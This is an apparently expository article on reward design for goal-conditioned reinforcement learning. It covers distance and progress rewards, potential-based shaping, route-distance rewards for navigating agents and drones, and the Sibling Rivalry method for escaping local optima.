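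In 2024 the researchers could not explain why their agent explored so well. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, found that the agent is in effect rewarded at each step for being in a state that resembles the goal, measured by ψ(s)·ψ(g). This is a kind of distance reward, but it changes as the agent learns. At first every state looks similar to the goal. As the network learns to tell visited states apart, it drops the features they all share, including their resemblance to the goal, so places the agent has visited without success earn less reward. Once the agent reaches the goal, the states along the path it took become more similar to the goal, and the agent follows that path again.

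In the corridor, the closed end would stop attracting the agent after enough failed attempts, while the unvisited upper arm would still attract it. Bastankhah and colleagues note that the agent could become trapped if the similarity did not fall. They tested this explanation in a four-room maze. When they gave a patch of floor the same representation as the goal, the agent kept visiting it, even on attempts that later reached the real goal. When they gave one room the opposite representation, the agent avoided it.

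Plain contrastive learning still struggles as tasks get longer. Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, added a planner that uses the learned representations to place waypoints between the agent and its goal, with more waypoints for harder goals. Their agent learned to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards or demonstrations. Versions with a fixed number of waypoints made little progress on the eight-cube task. In two mazes where the goal was always the farthest point, SAC with relabelling never succeeded, plain contrastive learning had some success, and the version with a planner had more. Park and colleagues did not include a distance reward in their main comparisons, so their results show how far agents can get without one, but not how well one would have worked.

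### What decides between the two rewards

Bending a path and lengthening it affect the two rewards differently. If the U-shaped corridor were straightened into a row of fifteen squares, a random agent would still take 396 steps on average to reach the goal from the same position along the route, so a sparse reward would be no easier to find. A distance reward would work much better because the trap would disappear. If the straight corridor were then made twice as long, a random agent would take about four times as long to reach the goal, but the distance reward would still guide an agent toward it from every square.

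*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) argues that reward density, the share of possible transitions that give more than the usual reward, does not reliably show how hard a task is. In the corridor, for example, only one of the 56 combinations of square and move leads to the goal, wherever the agent starts. But moving the start from (3,0) to (3,2) cuts the average time for random moves to reach the goal from 396 steps to 156. A designer can measure this difference before training by counting how often an untrained agent reaches the goal.

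Whether a distance reward helps depends largely on whether it keeps improving along the way to the goal. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) analyses a simple learner whose reward has a single peak. The learner approaches that peak exponentially fast, without needing a complicated sequence of practice tasks. However, the peak may not be at the target, because the reward also penalizes effort. If effort and distance have equal weight, the best action goes only halfway. A single peak also doesn't help an agent whose clumsy early actions mostly increase the distance, as in the tasks with pixels and boxes.

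If an untrained agent reaches the goal fairly often, a sparse reward with a penalty for each step is usually safer, since a distance reward mainly shortens training and may lead to a worse policy. If the agent almost never reaches the goal but can get steadily closer to it, a distance reward is worth using. The hardest tasks, such as the hard maze and the spiral, have long detours and no early successes. There, novelty search and contrastive learning worked because they drove the agent away from places it had already tried. A better distance measure is another option, as on the lava grid.

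## Rewards for progress and distances measured along the route

Shortest-path shaping helped on the lava grid, and straight-line shaping did not. A designer who uses a distance has to choose how to measure it and how to turn it into rewards, and either choice can create a local optimum.

### Four ways to pay for a distance

Let d(s) be the straight-line distance from state s to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, the designer can pay it in several ways:

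- Position: −d(s′).
- Progress: d(s) − d(s′), which is positive when the agent gets closer and negative when it moves away.
- Positive progress only: the same amount, but 0 when the agent moves away.
- Potential-based shaping: γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the potential Φ gives every state a number. Here Φ(s) = −d(s).

The table compares three attempts in the corridor, each lasting at most 50 steps. In one, the agent walks the route to the goal, which ends the episode. In another, it walks to (0,0) and waits. In the third, it paces between the start and (4,0), the next square to the right. The last row gives the sum of rewards discounted with γ = 0.99, and the other rows give undiscounted sums.

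| Payment for | Route to the goal | Waiting at (0,0) | Pacing at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | −43.26 | −101.06 | −201.94 |
| Progress | 3.61 | 1.61 | 0.00 |
| Positive progress only | 6.32 | 1.61 | 21.66 |
| Potential-based shaping | 3.61 | 2.40 | 1.42 |

When the agent is rewarded for progress, the intermediate distances cancel, so its total reward is the starting distance minus the final distance. It receives 1.61 for going to the closed end and 3.61 for reaching the goal, however long the episode lasts. This is an improvement on rewarding position, which makes waiting the better policy in short episodes.

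The local optimum still remains with progress rewards. An agent on its way to the goal has a total reward of −2.72 when it reaches (6,0), and an early attempt that ends there keeps that total. Each total is 3.61 minus the final distance, so progress rewards rank failed attempts exactly as the end-of-episode reward did in the earlier calculation, and learning in small steps still pushes the policy to the left.

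If the learner discounts future rewards, progress payments can also bring back the incentive to wait. For an attempt that ends at the goal or goes on forever, grouping the terms by distance gives

total = d(s₀) − (1 − γ) × [d(s₁) + γd(s₂) + γ²d(s₃) + …].

The term in brackets is the discounted penalty for an agent rewarded for position. The two kinds of reward therefore have the same best policy, and in the corridor that policy is to wait whenever γ is below about 0.94. With γ = 0.9, waiting at (0,0) gives a return of 1.50, while following the route gives 0.55. A bonus of 1 at the goal would add only 0.35 to the route's return, because it is discounted over ten steps.

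### Rewards that an agent can collect in circles

Rewarding only positive progress removes the penalty for the three steps to (6,0) on the detour, but it also lets the agent collect reward for the same progress indefinitely. Each round trip between (1,0) and (0,0) earns 0.24. Pacing between the start and (4,0) earns 0.87 per round trip, and 50 steps of it earn more than three times as much as walking to the goal. The agent therefore gets the most reward by putting off its arrival for as long as it can.

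Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

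Klassen's slides include a smaller version, in which an agent moves along a row of states and receives −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the round trip gives −2, as it did before shaping.

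### Why potential-based shaping keeps the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. They traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that are not potential-based.

Suppose an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, and the agent receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step on top of the task reward. With discounting, the extra payments add up to

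[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contains −γΦ(s₁). Every state in between cancels in the same way, like the sections of a folding telescope, and the sum is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent cannot change because it depends only on the starting state. In the corridor it is 3.61 whether the agent walks straight to the goal or paces for a thousand steps first, so only the task reward distinguishes good attempts from bad ones.

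The theorem also holds from every state along the way. Write Q(s, a) for the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Under potential-based shaping, this becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping changes the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The same shift applies to the values of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other form of extra reward can make a worse policy look best.

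Shaping that adds the same total to every attempt can still help through its timing. An agent that learns by estimating the value of each state gets the same updates from potential-based shaping as it would from starting with Φ as its first guess at those values. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that this equivalence explains both the speed-up and its dependence on the choice of Φ. A straight-line potential starts the corridor agent with the wrong estimate that the closed end is worth more than the start, and the agent has to correct it through experience.

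The ideal potential is the true value of each state. If every step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, the true value is minus the number of steps to the goal. With that potential, a step along the route in the corridor gives a total reward of −1 + 1 = 0, bumping into a wall gives −1, and a step the wrong way gives −2. The agent can then pick the best move by looking one step ahead. Ng and colleagues tested approximations of this potential on an open grid, where the agent moves as intended 80% of the time. They used minus the number of squares to the goal, counted along rows and columns, divided by 0.8. On a grid without walls, that count equals the length of the shortest path, so their experiments did not test cases where the two differ.

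### What happens at the end of an episode

The cancellation leaves one term that the agent can influence, γ^T Φ(s_T), because its actions decide where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this can reverse the agent's preferences. In its example, the agent can move from one state to either of two states that end the episode. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, about 0.1.

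The remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state an episode stops. An agent that has climbed to a high potential then loses its gains on the last step, and an agent that has lost potential recovers it. Grześ earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but that does not work because the same differences in potential can occur one step earlier.

Grześ also applies this rule to episodes that run out of time. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential there, because the agent could have gone on from that state. In the corridor table, the waiting agent gets 2.40 with the ordinary potential and would get 3.61 under Grześ's rule, the same as for reaching the goal. On Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, where episodes last up to 324 steps and γ is 0.99, the choice hardly matters because the leftover term shrinks to about 4% of the potential at the last state.

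### Two side effects for an agent that is still learning

The theorem concerns whole episodes, but a learning algorithm such as PPO adjusts the policy using individual rewards and short stretches of an attempt. At that scale, the rewards from potential-based shaping can be quite different from those of the original task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar derive two consequences for negative potentials, which include any potential equal to minus a distance.

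One is a small bonus for standing still. When Φ(s) = −d(s), the payment for a step splits into

d(s) − d(s′) + (1 − γ)d(s′).

The first part is ordinary progress. The rest grows with distance from the goal and is positive at every step that ends short of it, even if the agent bumps into a wall. With γ = 0.99, waiting at (0,0) earns 0.02 per step and waiting at (6,0) earns 0.06. Adding a constant to the potential can turn this bonus into a penalty, but the final step into the goal then earns less.

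The other consequence is a large reward for ending the episode in any way. The potential jumps from −d(s) to zero at a terminal state, so the last step brings a reward of d(s). If there were a pit next to (6,0) and falling in ended the episode, the fall would bring 6.32, while the step up towards the goal brings 0.30. The fall gives the agent no advantage over the whole episode, because the three steps to (6,0) lose it about 2.71, which brings its total back to about 3.61. But an agent that has not yet learned accurate values may respond to the 6.32. Agents rewarded for reaching subgoals can die early for a related reason.

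### Shortest-path and straight-line potentials on the same grid

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured these effects in 160 training runs of 3 million steps each, on the same lava and wall grids as before. Both grids come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid-world tasks. The researchers chose their main comparisons and statistical tests in advance. They gave some agents a 5 × 5 view instead of 7 × 7, and divided each distance by its starting value so that both potentials began at −1.

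The final success rates compared earlier are from the lava task with the larger view. The table adds the smaller view and two other measures. One is the success rate averaged over all of training, which is higher when an agent learns faster. The other is the share of attempts that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

| Reward on the lava grid | Average success, 7 × 7 view | Average success, 5 × 5 view | Early deaths, 7 × 7 view | Early deaths, 5 × 5 view |
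|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 56% | 44% | 23% | 19% |
| Sparse plus straight-line potential | 45% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
| Sparse plus shortest-path potential | 84% | 79% | 29% | 43% |
| Sparse plus positive-only progress | 0% | not tested | 8% | not tested |

The shortest-path potential beat both the straight-line potential and the sparse reward with both views. Its advantage over the sparse reward was borderline for the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple tests) and much clearer for the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential never did detectably better than the sparse reward.

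Early deaths rose with both potentials, as expected from the analysis of terminal states. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava gives a reward of about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Penalizing squares next to the lava did not speed up learning. The opening is in the same row as the lava, so the penalty also applies to the only way through.

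None of the 20 agents trained with the positive-only bonus (ten on each task) learned. The bonus used the same straight-line distance that worked for agents on the wall grid in its potential-based form. When each trained agent always took its most probable action, it went in loops in nearly every attempt. The analysis had predicted this, because pacing between two neighbouring squares forever is worth about 2.0 with discounting, which is comparable to what the agent gets for reaching the goal. The table also shows few early deaths, which fits this explanation because an agent that paces on safe ground stays away from the lava.

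The shortest-path potential also failed in one setting, the wall grid with the 5 × 5 view. Three of ten agents never learned, while all ten with the sparse reward did. The three ran out of time in almost every attempt, and a timed-out attempt earned more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than a successful one (2.11 to 2.14). The bonus for standing still was an obvious possible cause.

The researchers then trained ten more agents with the potential raised by 1, which turns the bonus into a penalty. Two of them still never learned, and looping was no less common. The bonus alone therefore cannot explain the failures.

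Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other explanations, which they did not test. The agent's value estimates must now include the potential, which depends on its position on a map it cannot see, and this may be too hard to estimate with a small view. Their software also rescales rewards during training, which breaks the exact equivalence between potential-based shaping and starting with better value estimates. The study covers two small tasks and one set of PPO settings, so the failure rate could differ with other tasks or settings.

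### Route distance in navigation

Rewarding progress along the route is standard in navigation research. *Habitat* (2019) introduced a simulator in which an agent moves through scans of real buildings. In its PointGoal task, the agent has to reach a point specified relative to its own position, such as 5 metres north and 10 metres east. *GridToPix* (2021) describes the change in shortest-path distance to the goal as the traditional reward for this task.

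Song (2025), in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, gives a typical version:

r = d(before) − d(after) − 0.0001, plus 2.5 on success,

where d is the route distance in metres. At each step the agent can move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees, or stop. An agent that starts 10 metres away by the route collects 10 for covering the distance and 2.5 for arriving, and it loses at most 0.05 through the time cost in a 500-step episode.

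When Song removed the distance term, the agent failed completely. In principle, the success reward and the time penalty should be enough to teach it the shortest path, but Song argues that errors in the agent's value estimates limit how well these rewards work over a long trip. The experiment shows how much the agent needed a dense signal, but it does not compare route distance with straight-line distance, which might also have taught the agent something.

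This reward does not multiply the new distance by the discount factor, so the theorem does not cover it when the learner discounts. With route distance, that usually does little harm. An agent on the shortest path is always about as close to the goal along the route as it could be by that time, so it also does best when the reward is for position. In the corridor, an agent rewarded for route progress gains 1 with every correct step, and its total reward is −3 when it reaches the closed end.

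Rewarding progress does little to discourage wandering, because a step forward and a step back cancel and the agent loses only the time penalty. In *Think before Go*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a reward of this kind for agents that look for the place shown in a photograph, and they report that it leaves the agents prone to short oscillations and backtracking. They added a penalty for distance travelled and for doubling back. Their full system, which also uses a language model to plan a few steps ahead, reached the goal in 94.0% of test episodes, compared with 92.9% for the best earlier system.

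Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, compared straight-line and route distance. They trained simulated drones with PPO to fly through fields of obstacles using a depth camera. Before training, they used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, to calculate the route distance to the goal from every point in each training scene. At each step, the drone was rewarded for its progress as measured by these distances, up to a fixed limit. They then tested the trained drones 400 times at each speed in eight new scenes.

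| Target speed | Success with straight-line distance | Success with route distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 metres per second | 52% | 62% |
| 5 metres per second | 35% | 68% |
| 7 metres per second | 21% | 56% |
| 9 metres per second | 0% | 44% |

The advantage grows with speed up to 9 metres per second, where drones rewarded for straight-line progress never succeeded. The drones were trained with rewards based on a map, but in the tests they found their way around obstacles using only their cameras and other onboard sensors. Route distance alone did not make them safe. When the researchers also penalized flying fast towards nearby obstacles, the success rate at 5 metres per second rose from 68% to 94%. Khabibullaev and Dandekar add that the study does not separate the effect of the distance from the effect of how the reward is calculated from it.

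### A map that is still growing

Outside a simulator, a robot often has no map when it sets out. In *ScanDreamer*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a simulated drone build a map from its depth camera as it flew, and rewarded it for progress on that map. Unexplored space counts as open, so the estimated route to the goal is at first nearly a straight line. The drone recalculates the estimate regularly and whenever it sees a new obstacle.

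In the corridor, suppose the agent notices a wall square only when it stands next to it. At the start it knows only of the wall square directly above it, and the estimated distance is 5 steps. A step left to (2,0) reveals another wall square, but there could still be a gap farther along, so the estimate falls to 4. The next step lowers it to 3. At (0,0) the agent finds that the last possible gap is also blocked. The shortest route still possible goes back past the start and takes 10 steps, so the estimate jumps from 3 to 10 and the agent receives a reward of −7.

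The agent has now collected 1 + 1 − 7 = −5. If it turns round and eventually reaches the goal, its total will be 5, the estimate it started with. The intermediate estimates still cancel although the map has changed, because each reward is the old estimate on the old map minus the new estimate on the new map. The agent therefore gains nothing in total by entering a dead end. But the rewards don't help it avoid the dead end either, because the first two steps to the left each bring 1, while the three steps to the right that lead to the bend each bring −1.

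Gao and colleagues also cap the reward for each step at three times the distance flown, plus a small allowance, so that a sudden drop in the estimate cannot produce a large reward. Negative rewards have no cap. Because of this rule and the lack of a discount factor, the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not cover the reward. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classic version of the theorem also assumes a fixed potential. Grześ points to later work that extends the theorem to changing potentials under mild conditions.

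The complete system reached the goal in 96.3% of 1,560 test flights. AirDreamer, an earlier system trained for comparison, is rewarded for straight-line progress and has no map. It succeeded in 59.6% of flights after the same amount of training. On layouts where the shortest path was at least twice the straight-line distance, the complete system succeeded in 94.2% of flights and AirDreamer in 22.9%. AirDreamer often failed by getting stuck in a local optimum. In 53% of its flights that ran out of time, the drone had covered more than a fifth of the straight-line distance to the goal but less than a fifth of the route.

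When Gao and colleagues added only the new progress reward to AirDreamer, success fell from 59.6% to 51.6%. It rose to 90.3% once the drone could also read the map and use it when practising on imagined flights. The researchers added these two abilities together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. They suspect that the reward only works for an agent that can see the map, because otherwise a newly discovered wall changes the reward for no reason the agent can detect.

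### When the agent cannot see what the reward measures

In a variation on the corridor, the opening is at the right end in half of the episodes and at the left end in the other half, and the agent sees only the squares next to it. A reward based on route distance, calculated from the true map, gives 1 for a first step to the right in half of the episodes and −1 in the rest. The average is zero, so the agent learns nothing from the reward about which way to step first. It has to walk to one end and look, and if that end is closed, it has to remember this on the way back, because the squares in the middle look the same as before. An agent without memory cannot do that, even if the distances are accurate.

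This may help explain why results with route distance vary. Zhang and colleagues gave their drones a form of memory, a fixed and correct map for the reward, and a camera that could see obstacles ahead. AirDreamer also has memory, but its reward shifted whenever the hidden map grew. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents had no memory, and their worst failures with the shortest-path potential occurred with the smaller view. These studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, and none of them varied the agent's memory while keeping the reward fixed.

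Needing a map for training is less of an obstacle in a simulator, where the designer already has the full layout. Outside a simulator, somebody has to survey the space first, or the robot has to build a map, as ScanDreamer does. Even a perfect floor plan gives only the length of a route, which may not match the number of steps a rolling ball or a fast drone needs. A floor plan is even less useful for estimating the steps left in tasks such as copying a picture or pushing a box, so the agent would have to learn that number from its own experience.

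## Sibling Rivalry: using a second attempt to leave a local optimum

Trott and colleagues developed a method for escaping local optima that needs no map and still uses the straight-line distance to the goal in the reward. The agent makes two attempts with the same policy, from the same start towards the same goal, and where one attempt ends changes the reward for the other. They call the paired attempts sibling rollouts and the method Sibling Rivalry.

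### A reward for keeping away from a trap

On the circular track described earlier, a hand-made bonus for avoiding the dead spot was enough to get the agent to its goal. Trott and colleagues turn that bonus into a general reward by adding an anti-goal ḡ, a state that the agent should keep away from:

r′(s, g, ḡ) = 1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, and min[0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ)] otherwise.

The agent loses reward for ending far from the goal and gains reward for ending far from the anti-goal, but an attempt that misses the goal earns at most 0. The table shows the reward at the end of an attempt in the corridor, with the anti-goal at (0,0).

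| Final square | Plain distance reward | Reward with the anti-goal at (0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0), closed end | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| (1,0) | −2.24 | −1.24 |
| (3,0), start | −3.61 | −0.61 |
| (6,0), before the bend | −6.32 | −0.32 |
| (6,1), in the bend | −6.08 | 0 |
| (3,2), upper arm | −3.00 | 0 |
| (1,2), next to the goal | −1.00 | 0 |
| (0,2), goal | 1 | 1 |

As the agent walks from the closed end towards the bend, the plain reward falls and the new one rises. From the bend onwards the new reward is 0, because every square there is at least as close to the goal as to the anti-goal. Without the limit of 0, an attempt ending at (1,2) would earn −1 + 2.24 = 1.24, more than an attempt that reaches the goal.

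A designer who places the anti-goal by hand has to know where the trap is, which depends on the goal. With the goal at (3,2), the trap is the start. If the anti-goal were still at (0,0), an attempt that ended at the start would earn 0, the highest reward a failed attempt can get. Trott and colleagues warn that a fixed anti-goal can create a new local optimum in this way.

### Letting the sibling mark the trap

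Sibling Rivalry takes its anti-goals from the agent's own attempts. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy twice from the same start towards the same goal, and let both attempts finish.
2. Recalculate each attempt's reward with r′, using the place where the other attempt ended as the anti-goal.
3. Find out which attempt ended closer to the goal. Always learn from the farther one.
4. Learn from the closer one only if it reached the goal or ended within a distance ε of its sibling.
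5. After several such pairs, update the policy with an ordinary learning algorithm such as PPO.

The fourth step discards the attempt that did better, because if the algorithm learned from both, it would favour the one that ended in the trap. Suppose one attempt ends at (0,0) and the other at (3,0). The farther attempt earns −0.61, as in the table. The closer one has its anti-goal at (3,0), three squares away, so it earns min[0, −2 + 3] = 0.

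PPO also trains a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward to expect from each state, and scores each attempt by how far its reward differs from that estimate. In Sibling Rivalry the critic receives the state, the goal and the anti-goal, because the reward for a final square depends on where the sibling ended. An attempt that ends at (3,0) gets −0.61 if its sibling ended at (0,0), −1.61 if the sibling ended at (3,2), and −3.61 if the sibling also ended at (3,0). The policy receives only the state and the goal, because the anti-goal, the sibling's final square, is unknown until both attempts are over, and after training there is no sibling.

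### From the closed end to the goal

An agent that has settled at (0,0) ends nearly all its attempts there. If two attempts both end at (0,0), each earns −2. A stray attempt that ends at (1,0) earns −1.24, and one that ends at (6,0) earns −0.32. These stray attempts scored worse than average under the plain distance reward but now score better than average, so the updates make moves to the right more likely and the policy leaves the local optimum.

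Beyond the bend, however, the reward with a sibling at (0,0) is 0 on every square short of the goal, so it does not guide the agent through the last seven steps. An agent that walks straight to (6,1) and then moves at random still reaches the goal within the 20-step limit about once in 74 attempts, compared with once in 2,300 for an untrained agent. Each success earns 1, and the algorithm always learns from it.

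The siblings can also help on the upper arm, once both attempts end there. Suppose one ends at (5,2) and the other at (4,2). The farther attempt earns −5 + 1 = −4, and it would also have earned −6 + 2 = −4 by ending at (6,2). On a straight line, ending farther away increases both distances equally, so the increases cancel and the farther attempt's reward depends only on where its sibling ended. The closer attempt earns −4 + 1 = −3, which favours moving on, but it counts only if ε is at least 1.

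A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, raised this problem before it had been tested. The reviewer asked how an agent in a long, narrow corridor could make progress if the algorithm pushed it back from wherever its better attempt had ended, and why learning from both attempts would not push it forward and backward at once. Trott and colleagues replied that the two distance terms do not cancel out, and pointed to new experiments in which Sibling Rivalry easily solved straight corridors of every length they tried, from 5 to 25 units. The sums above suggest that progress on a perfectly straight line has to come from the closer attempts that the threshold admits and from lucky successes.

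A large threshold causes a problem on the lower arm. If ε is 2 or more, an attempt that ends at (0,0) counts even when its sibling ended at (2,0), and it earns 0, the same reward as an attempt that has rounded the bend. With ε between 1 and 2, the closer attempt counts only when the two end on the same square or on neighbouring ones. This gives the agent an incentive to move along the upper arm, but also a weaker incentive to move back towards the closed end on the lower arm. With ε below 1, the agent has neither incentive.

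### Why the closer attempt marks the trap

The formal argument in the paper's appendix starts from φ(τ), the chance that attempt τ beats a second attempt by the same policy. Write π(τ) for the probability that the policy produces τ. The appendix splits it into two parts:

ρᶜ(τ) = π(τ) × φ(τ), for the times when τ is the closer sibling,

ρᶠ(τ) = π(τ) × (1 − φ(τ)), for the times when it is the farther one.

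With the stand-in reward 2φ(τ) − 1 from the earlier account of traps, each attempt contributes to the policy update in proportion to π(τ) × (2φ(τ) − 1), which equals ρᶜ(τ) − ρᶠ(τ). Learning therefore strengthens the kinds of attempt that are more often the closer sibling than the farther one. Of every 1,000 attempts by the untrained agent in the corridor, about 138 end at (0,0), and about 118 of those beat their sibling. None of the 81 that end at (6,0) do.

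ρᶜ and ρᶠ are hard to calculate for a single attempt, but running a pair of attempts gives one sample from each. The closer attempt is a sample of where the distance reward is taking the policy. Sibling Rivalry counters this drift by usually leaving the closer attempt out of the policy update and rewarding the farther one for ending away from it. On the circular track, the closer attempts clustered at the dead spot early in training and at the goal later.

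This argument motivates the method but does not prove that it works. It concerns the stand-in reward, and its link to the distance reward remains a hypothesis. A second reviewer found the purpose of the derivation unclear for this reason. In their reply, published with the NeurIPS reviews, the researchers left formal analysis for future work.

### How the reward becomes sparse again

As the agent learns to reach the goal, r′ turns into the sparse reward. If one attempt succeeds and the other fails, the failed attempt's anti-goal is the goal itself or a point within the tolerance of it. The two distances in the failed attempt's reward then cancel, so it earns about 0. The successful attempt earns 1, so both attempts earn what they would under the sparse reward.

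The change is gradual because a failed attempt's penalty can never exceed its sibling's distance to the goal. This follows from the triangle inequality, since the agent's distance to the goal is at most its distance to the anti-goal plus the distance from the anti-goal to the goal. With a sibling at (0,0), the worst possible reward is −2, however far away the agent ends. If the agent fails one attempt in ten, nine out of ten failures have a successful sibling and earn about 0.

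Trott and colleagues conclude that the method preserves the policies that are best under the sparse reward. The second reviewer disagreed, calling the new reward a heuristic with no such guarantee. If some policy always reaches the goal, it earns 1 every time and no other policy can earn more, so the claim holds for the reward itself. The claim can fail when success depends partly on luck. Suppose one policy succeeds in 60% of attempts and otherwise ends 6 units from the goal, always at the same place. It earns an average of 0.6 − 0.16 × 6 = −0.36. A policy that succeeds in 50% of attempts and otherwise ends 1 unit away earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. The second policy earns more although it succeeds less often.

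### The experiments

The researchers compared Sibling Rivalry on four tasks with PPO or a similar algorithm trained on the plain distance reward. On three of the tasks, they also tried learning from a sparse reward with either hindsight relabelling or curiosity, which rewards the agent for reaching states that a network trained on its past experience predicts badly.

The point maze is a square of 10 by 10 units with exactly one path between any two cells. The agent starts near the bottom left corner, its goal is near the top right, and it has 50 steps. It observes its own coordinates and the goal's, but not the walls. In the ant maze, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk from one end of a U to the other. A high-level policy sets a new subgoal every 20 steps, up to 25 times, and a low-level policy moves the legs. Sibling Rivalry trained only the high-level policy, while the low-level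 policy learned from the plain distance to each subgoal. The third task is the picture-copying grid from the earlier section on traps.

The table gives the number of training runs, out of five, in which the agent found the goal. For the picture task, it describes the outcome instead.

| Method | Point maze | Ant maze | Picture copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, plain distance | 0 | 0 | no progress |
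| PPO, Sibling Rivalry | 5 | 5 | learned |
| Hindsight relabelling | 1 | 3 | learned quickly |
| Curiosity | 1 | 2 | failed |

Agents with the plain distance reward went to a corridor at the top of the point maze and stayed there. A second curiosity method, random network distillation, never found the goal in that maze. Relabelling found the goal in three ant-maze runs, but none of them reached a high success rate. Trott and colleagues report that agents with only the sparse reward failed in every environment, and they left those results out of the paper.

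The benefit over the plain distance reward, 5 against 0, is clear even with five runs. The lead over curiosity in the ant maze, 5 against 2, is less certain. The ant maze task was also harder than in earlier studies, because every goal was at the far end. Those studies drew goals from the whole maze, which lets an agent practise on nearby ones first.

In the picture task, the anti-goal removes the penalty for wrong toggles. With a plain distance reward, the agent learned to leave the grid blank. Suppose the picture has 20 lit pixels and the sibling attempt left the grid blank. Another blank attempt earns −20. An attempt that toggles one wrong pixel is 21 pixels away from the picture and 1 away from its sibling, so it earns −21 + 1 = −20. An attempt that toggles one correct pixel earns −19 + 1 = −18. Each wrong toggle now leaves the reward unchanged and each correct toggle adds 2, so the agent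 can keep toggling until it learns which pixels are right.

In the Minecraft task, the agent had 100 steps to copy one of 4,806 structures, each one or two blocks high. Trott and colleagues gave the reward after every block, as the change in distance that the block produced, which they found sped up training. The agent learned to build accurately and often matched the target exactly. The researchers tested no other methods on this task, so the results show that Sibling Rivalry works in a large environment but not how it compares with other methods there.

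An additional experiment compared Sibling Rivalry with the Grid Oracle, which divides the floor into regions and rewards the agent for each region it visits during an attempt, on top of the sparse reward. Agents found the goal somewhat faster with the Grid Oracle than with Sibling Rivalry, but they solved the two mazes less consistently, because an agent can cover a lot of floor without going to the goal.

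### Choosing the threshold

The threshold ε is the method's one additional setting, and the best value varies a lot between tasks. Trott and colleagues used 5 units in the point maze, 10 in the ant maze and infinity in the picture task, where the algorithm always learned from both attempts.

To see the threshold's effect, the researchers trained agents in the point maze with every whole number from 0 to 10. With low values, the algorithm discarded most of the closer attempts and the agent explored too much. It moved towards the goal slowly, and the siblings tended to end farther and farther apart. With high values, the agent explored too little and settled in the corridor at the top of the maze, as it did with the plain distance reward. With values in between, it used the distance to the goal while its attempts stayed varied enough to avoid the local optima. The researchers say a designer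 can tell these cases apart by tracking the success rate, the distance to the goal and the distance between siblings, and that a coarse search over values should normally be enough.

A coarse search may miss the right threshold when the trap is severe. The researchers also tested U-shaped mazes with total lengths from 7 to 31 units. In the longest, the trap was about 1.5 units from the goal on average, and the agent first had to move roughly ten times that far away. Only thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 gave good results in that maze. Curiosity and hindsight relabelling failed in both the longest straight maze and the longest U-shaped maze.

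The formula for r′ helps explain why the upper limit is so low. An attempt that ends in a trap 1.5 units from the goal gets 0, the best reward a failure can get, whenever its sibling ends at least 1.5 units from the trap. A threshold of 1.5 or more would admit such attempts. The closer a trap is to the goal, the smaller the safe range of thresholds, but the agent still needs a threshold large enough to learn from some of its better attempts. A third reviewer regretted that the designer has to search for ε because the algorithm cannot learn it.

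### What the method requires

Sibling Rivalry needs complete attempts, because it cannot calculate any reward until both siblings have ended. It also needs an on-policy learning algorithm, which learns only from attempts by the current policy. It therefore cannot reuse old attempts the way hindsight relabelling does, and with a small threshold it also discards up to half of the new ones.

Sibling Rivalry requires two attempts that start from the same state with the same goal. This is easy to arrange in most simulators but often impossible with a physical robot. It is also difficult in some simulators, and the first reviewer gave the example of DMLab, which builds a new map for every episode. In response to the reviewers, Trott and colleagues let the two siblings start from different random places in the usual starting area. Agents learned faster in the point maze and about equally fast in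 the picture task. The experiment did not cover siblings on different maps, where one attempt's final position may give no information about where the other gets stuck.

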